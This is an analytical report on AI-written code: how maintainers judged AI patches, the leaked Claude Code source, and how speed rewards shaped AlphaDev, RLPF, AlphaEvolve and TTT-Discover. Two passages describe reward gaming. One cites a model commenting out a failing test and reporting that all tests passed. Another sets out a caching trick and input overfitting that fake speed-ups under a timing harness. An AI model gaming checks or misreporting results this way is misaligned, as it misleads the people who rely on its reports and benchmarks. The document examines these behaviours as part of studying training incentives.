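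Of the 321 human projects with enough history, 59% were more eroded after January 2024 than before, but the typical increase was only 0.014, about half of what an agent adds in one stage. AI use or the projects' age could explain the increase.

### What maintainers refuse

Measures like these depend on what researchers choose to count, so it helps to ask the people who would maintain the code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without knowing who had written them. The agents ran on five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests.

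Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these. After METR adjusted for this inconsistency, about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests would still not have been merged.

The maintainers refused patches mainly because they didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or were of poor quality, for example because they were wordy or ignored the project's standards. The Decoder, an AI news site, emphasised that many of the refusals were for functional errors and not for style. Those errors show that the tests were incomplete, but they aren't evidence of whether the code looks human. Refusals for quality don't prove that the code is unlike human code either, since maintainers refuse untidy work from people for the same reasons.

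From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the main change was that more patches passed the tests and failed only on quality. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. These differences suggest that, as in the tests by Orlanski and colleagues, quality doesn't simply fall as models become more capable, and that the developer matters.

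METR doesn't regard the result as a fair comparison between agents and people, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. The maintainers also had no automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. All five models are now well behind the best current models.

### The Claude Code source

Outsiders can seldom inspect large programs that agents have written for real use. One exception is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A packaging mistake by Anthropic exposed about 512,000 lines of its source on 31 March 2026. Tech Trenches' *The Snake That Ate Itself*, a hostile blog post, describes one function of 3,167 lines with 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep. The function ran the main agent loop and also handled sign-in to Amazon's cloud service, usage limits, plugins and recovery from interruptions.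 One commenter thought it should be eight to ten separate modules.

By the formula in *SlopCodeBench*, this function has a mass of about 27,400, equal to that of nearly 1,100 functions with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines each. Yet the commenter could read it and list what it did. It has a familiar fault, which is that a person or a model kept adding to it instead of dividing it. Another much-discussed detail was a search for swear words to detect frustrated users, an old technique that takes little compute. A comment elsewhere in the code describes, with figures, how a bug was wasting about 250,000 requests a day. None of this looks like a departure from human conventions.

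It isn't clear how much of the leaked code Claude wrote. Boris Cherny, who leads work on Claude Code, said in December 2025 that Claude had written all of his own contributions over the previous thirty days, about 40,000 lines, which is less than a tenth of the leaked code. He put Claude's share of the whole codebase at perhaps 80–90% in May 2025 and at 100% in March 2026. Critics quoted by Tech Trenches point out that nobody defined what such percentages count. They could refer to lines, commits or effort, and they don't show who wrote the 3,167-line function or who decided to leave it that long.

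The cause is just as uncertain. A function like this could result from agents repeatedly extending the code, as happened on a smaller scale in the tests by Orlanski and colleagues, or from a team that values speed over tidiness. After the leak, Cherny said the answer was to go faster, with more automation and more checking by Claude, rather than to add process. The post may also be unreliable, because it gives three files a combined length of 100,000 lines but puts the core of the program at 64,464 lines, possibly because it confused lines with kilobytes.

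### Typical lines, untidy programs

George Hotz, a programmer and hacker who spent six months trying coding agents, regards language models as statistical models that "mimic the distribution of programming", according to The Decoder's *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"*. This would explain why so much model-written code looks familiar. He thinks the models' mistakes are becoming harder to notice because the imitation is getting better, so the danger on this view is wrong code that looks human.

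The same article quotes Andrej Karpathy, who is far more optimistic about agents and had just joined Anthropic. He still finds their code "very bloaty", with "a lot of copy paste" and "awkward abstractions that are brittle". The copying he describes matches the duplication that Huang et al. and Orlanski et al. measured.

Hotz's and Karpathy's descriptions are compatible because Hotz is talking about how plausible the code looks and Karpathy about how it is organised. A model can write each function much as a person would and still duplicate one if it didn't search for the existing version. The evidence on names and predictability supports Hotz's description at the level of individual lines.

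Imitation alone explains less about whole programs. A model that imitated people perfectly would write code as varied as theirs and copy about as often, but the models seem to do neither. Hotz's example of a model that comments out a failing test and reports that all tests passed also fits his theory poorly. People sometimes do this too, but a reward for passing tests gives a model a direct incentive to do it, and imitation doesn't.

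## Whether rewarding speed produces new algorithms

A pass-or-fail reward is the same for every working program, so a model gets no extra reward for replacing one with a better one. A speed reward keeps rising as working programs get faster, so it favors a strange program over an ordinary one if the strange one runs faster.

For `first_repeat`, a reward based on running time would strongly favour keeping a set over comparing every pair of values. It would also favour a still faster method if the model ever wrote one. Because faster working programs get higher rewards than slower ones, it can outweigh a model's preference for familiar methods even under a KL penalty.

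With a speed reward, GRPO still learns from groups in which every program passes. The faster programs score above zero and the slower ones below, so training makes some correct programs less likely.

Speed puts almost no pressure on surface style, because names, spacing and comments have practically no effect on running time.

A program can be faster than earlier ones without using a new algorithm. It may arrange the same steps more cleverly as machine instructions, or apply known techniques more thoroughly.

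### AlphaDev and one saved instruction

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev is the best-known early case. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how it was trained to write short sorting routines in assembly language, where each line is one basic processor instruction. AlphaDev extends AlphaZero and treats programming as a game in which each move adds an instruction. It is not a language model and did not learn from human code. Its reward depends on whether the program sorts the test inputs correctly and on how fast the program is, measured by its length or running time.

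The human benchmarks for AlphaDev were sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two values and swap them if they are in the wrong order. AlphaDev sorted three values in 17 instructions instead of 18, and five values in 42 instead of 46. For four values, both routines used 28.

One of the savings occurs when a sorting network must put the smallest of three values, A, B and C, first. The standard version computes min(A, B, C). If an earlier step has already made sure that B is no larger than C, min(A, B) always gives the same answer, so leaving C out saves one instruction. The same pattern appears in sorting networks of various sizes.

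The program still follows the same sorting network, so this is closer to a better arrangement of instructions than to an algorithmic discovery, the term Mankowitz and colleagues use. AlphaDev's routine for lists of two to four values differs more from the human one. The human routine checks the length of the list and calls the matching network. For three or four values, AlphaDev's routine always sorts the first three, then uses a simplified routine to place the fourth if there is one. This is a different algorithm from the human one, although adding values one at a time to a sorted list is an old idea.

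When the team rewarded AlphaDev for shorter measured running times, its routines for sorting up to three, four and five values took about 4%, 5% and 6% less time than the human ones. The team also translated the routines for exactly three, four and five values into C++, and these were added to LLVM's standard library. Mankowitz and colleagues report that this sped up the library's sorting by up to 70% for five values but only about 1.7% for more than 250,000, probably because most of the time in a large sort goes to other steps. Part of the gain came from avoiding branches (points where a program chooses between paths) rather than from the saved instruction.

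The researchers also tried a search that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps the ones that help. It did worse than AlphaDev when it started from nothing, even though it explored up to 31 trillion programs and AlphaDev explored at most 12 million. When it started from a nearly optimal program, it found competitive routines for sorting a fixed number of values. Selection for speed can therefore find similar savings without reinforcement learning when it starts near a good human program.

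### Training a language model on measured speed

AlphaDev had no human coding habits to lose, so it can't show what a speed reward does to a model that has them. Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *RLPF*, trained such a model, Qwen3-32B. In each task, the model sees a slow but working program and writes a faster replacement. The team also has an expert's version, which the prompt doesn't include. The main part of the reward for a working program is

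share of the gap closed = (slow time − model's time) / (slow time − expert's time)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Beating the slow program adds 0.16, and matching the expert adds another 0.10. Suppose the slow program takes 100 milliseconds and the expert's takes 20. A replacement that takes 60 earns 0.66, and one that takes 20 earns 1.26. One that takes 10 also earns 1.26. The reward stops rising at the expert's speed, so it gives the model no reason to look for a method better than the expert's.

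Failed programs earn between −0.05 and 0.10, depending on whether they compile and run, and every working program earns at least 0.15. The team trained the model on 1,413 tasks and tested it on 306 from different families. They also trained versions with simpler rewards. The table shows percentages of all the test tasks.

| Reward in training | Program works | Beats the slow program | Matches the expert |
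|---|---|---|---|
| No such training | 11.1 | 8.2 | 5.6 |
| Passing tests only | 50.0 | 31.7 | 16.3 |
| Running time only | 37.9 | 31.7 | 17.6 |
| Full RLPF reward | 54.6 | 46.4 | 25.8 |

Rewarding only passed tests produced almost as many working programs as the full reward did, but 37% of them were no faster than the programs they replaced, compared with 15% under the full reward. This is good evidence that rewarding speed changes which working programs a model tends to write, though each result comes from a single training run.

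The largest gains came from well-known optimizations. In one task, parallel threads lost time coordinating their updates to a sum, and the trained model's program ran 101 times as fast by greatly reducing that coordination. In another, which counted bits, the program ran 51 times as fast because it used a better low-level operation. The model did much worse where the expert had used a better design. On 19 tasks about looking up values in sorted intervals, all its programs worked and 18 ran faster than the slow version, but on average they closed only 1% of the gap to the expert's program.

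Jing and colleagues explain that matching an expert often requires a different algorithm or memory layout, which a single score may not reveal. General ability helped more than RLPF training did. GPT-5.4, which did not receive that training, matched the expert on 50.7% of the tasks.

The study didn't measure readability. Any change in style would also be hard to attribute to the speed reward, because training capped each answer at 768 tokens, which discouraged long answers.

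Earlier projects rewarded the speed-up itself. Jing and colleagues cite SuperCoder (2025), which applied reinforcement learning to assembly code, and CUDA-L1 (2025), which applied it to GPU kernels (the programs that run on graphics chips). A speed-up reward that isn't capped at an expert's time does more to encourage a search for something new. But speed-ups are hard to compare across tasks, and they give no guidance while every attempt fails.

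### Selection with a fixed model

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025), selects programs without retraining the language models that write them. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator to score programs. The models then propose changes to the better programs found so far. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only the top-ranked correct results go back into the pool. The models' habits stay the same, but the programs can still move away from them because later changes build on programs selected earlier.

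Some of AlphaEvolve's gains came from changing how computations were arranged at a low level. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve changed GPU instructions that engineers usually leave to the compiler, which sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a kernel used in language models, by up to 32.5%. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces, which made another kernel 23% faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini model by 1%.

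Code selected for performance can still be readable. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning work to Google's data centres that recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources. According to The Decoder, DeepMind says that people can easily read and understand the rule. DeepMind is describing its own system, but it had a practical reason to want a readable rule, since engineers have to maintain it.

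AlphaEvolve designed much of an optimisation procedure that then found several new algorithms for multiplying matrices. These are a stronger case of novelty than AlphaDev's saved instruction, though they came from work on a mathematical problem and not from speeding up existing software.

A high final score doesn't show what kind of change produced it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems on mathematics and contest problems. A language model labelled every edit, and its labels mostly agreed with a person's on a sample of 200. The most common kind of edit was tuning numbers. Changes to a program's overall design were rarer but more likely to raise its score.

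The researchers then took programs from the middle of the mathematics runs and adjusted only their numbers, using 24 evaluations per program. Tuning alone matched or beat the run's final best score in 13 of the 15 cases where they could make the comparison, so much of the later progress didn't need new structure. These tasks didn't reward speed, and the team didn't test AlphaEvolve itself, so the share of progress that tuning can explain may be different for kernels.

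Tuning can still make code harder to read. In the mathematics runs, the best program typically had 1.7 times as many numeric constants as the starting program, but only 1.33 times as many lines. Unexplained numbers were one of the main complaints about GPT-6 Astra's code. Selecting programs by score can apparently add such numbers even without retraining the model.

People deserve some of the credit for what these systems find. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that two simple methods matched or beat elaborate evolutionary systems and that the set-up around the search mattered more than the search method. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

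### Training during the search

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a model while it searched. Their system, TTT-Discover, applies reinforcement learning to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on a single problem. It needs only one excellent program, so it gives the best attempts far more weight:

weight = exp(kR) / average of exp(kR)

Here R is an attempt's reward, and k sets how strongly training favours the attempts with the highest reward. Suppose seven working programs get a reward of 1.0 and a slightly faster one gets 1.1. With k at 20, the faster program has a weight of about 4.1 and each of the others has 0.56. Training subtracts 1 from each weight, so it makes the fastest program more likely and the other seven less likely, although all eight are correct. A KL penalty limits this change.

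The main test of speed was TriMul, a past competition run by the GPU programming community GPUMode. Entrants wrote kernels for an operation used in AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. TTT-Discover made 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, at a cost of about $500. It timed them only on NVIDIA's H100 chip, but the team also tested the best kernels on three other chips. Times are in microseconds.

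| Chip | Best human entry | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 1,371 | 1,161 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 4,531 | 2,198 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 1,039 | 914 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,516 | 1,556 |

Both training and search mattered. On the team's own H100 timer, the full method reached 1,203 microseconds. When the team kept the search but stopped training the model, the best time was 2,061 microseconds, slower than the best human entry. When it kept the training but started every attempt from scratch, the best time was 5,274, hardly better than the 5,352 from 25,600 independent attempts. The team tried each variant only once, but the gaps between the full method and these variants are large.

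Three GPUMode organisers reviewed the winning kernel. They agreed with its premise that the operation spends most of its time moving data. The kernel therefore combines steps that would otherwise each read from and write to memory. It also stores intermediate values as 16-bit numbers and uses an existing library, cuBLAS, for the largest multiplications. The organisers called this approach "similar to the current best human solutions, but executed on better". Most human entrants had not combined some of the more complex steps.

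This review is the most direct evidence available on whether a speed reward led a language model to a new algorithm. The reward did not do so for this kernel. The organisers also warned that 16-bit numbers, which the competition allowed, might cause numerical problems in full workloads.

In a second GPUMode competition, TTT-Discover didn't reliably beat the best human entry. Its fastest kernels relied mainly on particular settings of `torch.compile`, an existing tool that optimises code automatically. Here the speed reward favoured calling a standard tool over writing more specialised code.

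Code can also find a new result without using new techniques. On a problem in number theory, TTT-Discover improved a known bound with an asymmetric function of 600 pieces, whereas AlphaEvolve's earlier solution was symmetric and had 95. The program that found the 600-piece function combined gradient descent, random hill climbing and simulated annealing, all of which are standard.

Training during the search does not always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) found that on another set of kernel tasks, one to five steps of training did worse than both search alone and random sampling. TTT-Discover trained for about 50 steps, which may explain the difference. For TriMul, *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model to guide a larger, fixed model that writes the code. This training can influence which algorithm the larger model tries without changing its coding habits.

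### Speed-ups that are not real

A timer can be as incomplete a measure of code as a set of tests. A version of `first_repeat` could save its answer with the list's memory address and return that answer whenever it received the same list again. If the harness called it a thousand times with one list, it would look extremely fast, though only the first call computed the answer. It would also give a wrong answer if the list changed between calls. Such code might look like a surprising new algorithm, but its speed comes from exploiting the repeated calls in the timing test.

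Code can also be fast only on the inputs that the harness times. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) notes that speed-ups shrink in real use when developers score kernels on only a few input sizes. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on private tests, they similarly found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems.

Timing noise also matters because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can magnify an accidental difference between equally fast programs. Jing and colleagues timed each program only once during training, but used the median of three timings in the final tests.

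These objections apply to some results more than others. AlphaDev's developers tested the routine for three values on every ordering of its inputs and measured its speed on 100 machines. The result for its faster decoder for the VarInt data format is less certain, because they checked it on only 80 inputs. TTT-Discover's kernels were also fast on three chips not used in training, so their speed probably doesn't come from a trick specific to the H100 timer. It is still unclear whether they are fast on other input sizes, or whether the lower precision is safe.

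### The right human baseline

Even when a speed-up is real, comparing the code with an ordinary Python project would be misleading. Human performance engineers also write code that is hard to read, because they have to fit it closely to the hardware. *Ave* (2026) gives the example of a handwritten assembly kernel in AITER, a library for AMD's chips. The kernel has 11 pipeline stages spread over two groups of threads, so that the chip can load some data while it calculates with other data. A reader can't follow one calculation from top to bottom, because its steps are mixed with steps from other calculations.

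By this standard, length and intricacy don't show that a kernel departs from human code. *Ask, Don't Equip* describes an AI agent, KernelSeek, that wrote a 3,600-line FlashAttention kernel for one generation of NVIDIA chips, partly in low-level GPU instructions. But several of the decisive gains came from ordinary fixes, such as removing an unnecessary wait that added about 38 microseconds to each call and correcting an outdated check.

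Fast code can still include explanations for a reader. *Ave* has its agents label pieces of data and write assertions about which values belong together. These checks are meant to catch data layout errors, which are common in such kernels, but they also record what the code is supposed to do. Pressure for correct code may therefore preserve some readable features that pressure for speed alone would not.

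Comparing a model's code with expert code is fair only where speed matters enough to justify code that is hard to read. If a model learned to write every function like a GPU kernel, its code would resemble some human code but wouldn't suit most projects. The evidence doesn't show whether this happens. After RLPF training, Qwen3-32B's programs ran about 4% faster on a separate set of problems, but Jing and colleagues didn't check whether the programs had also become harder to read.
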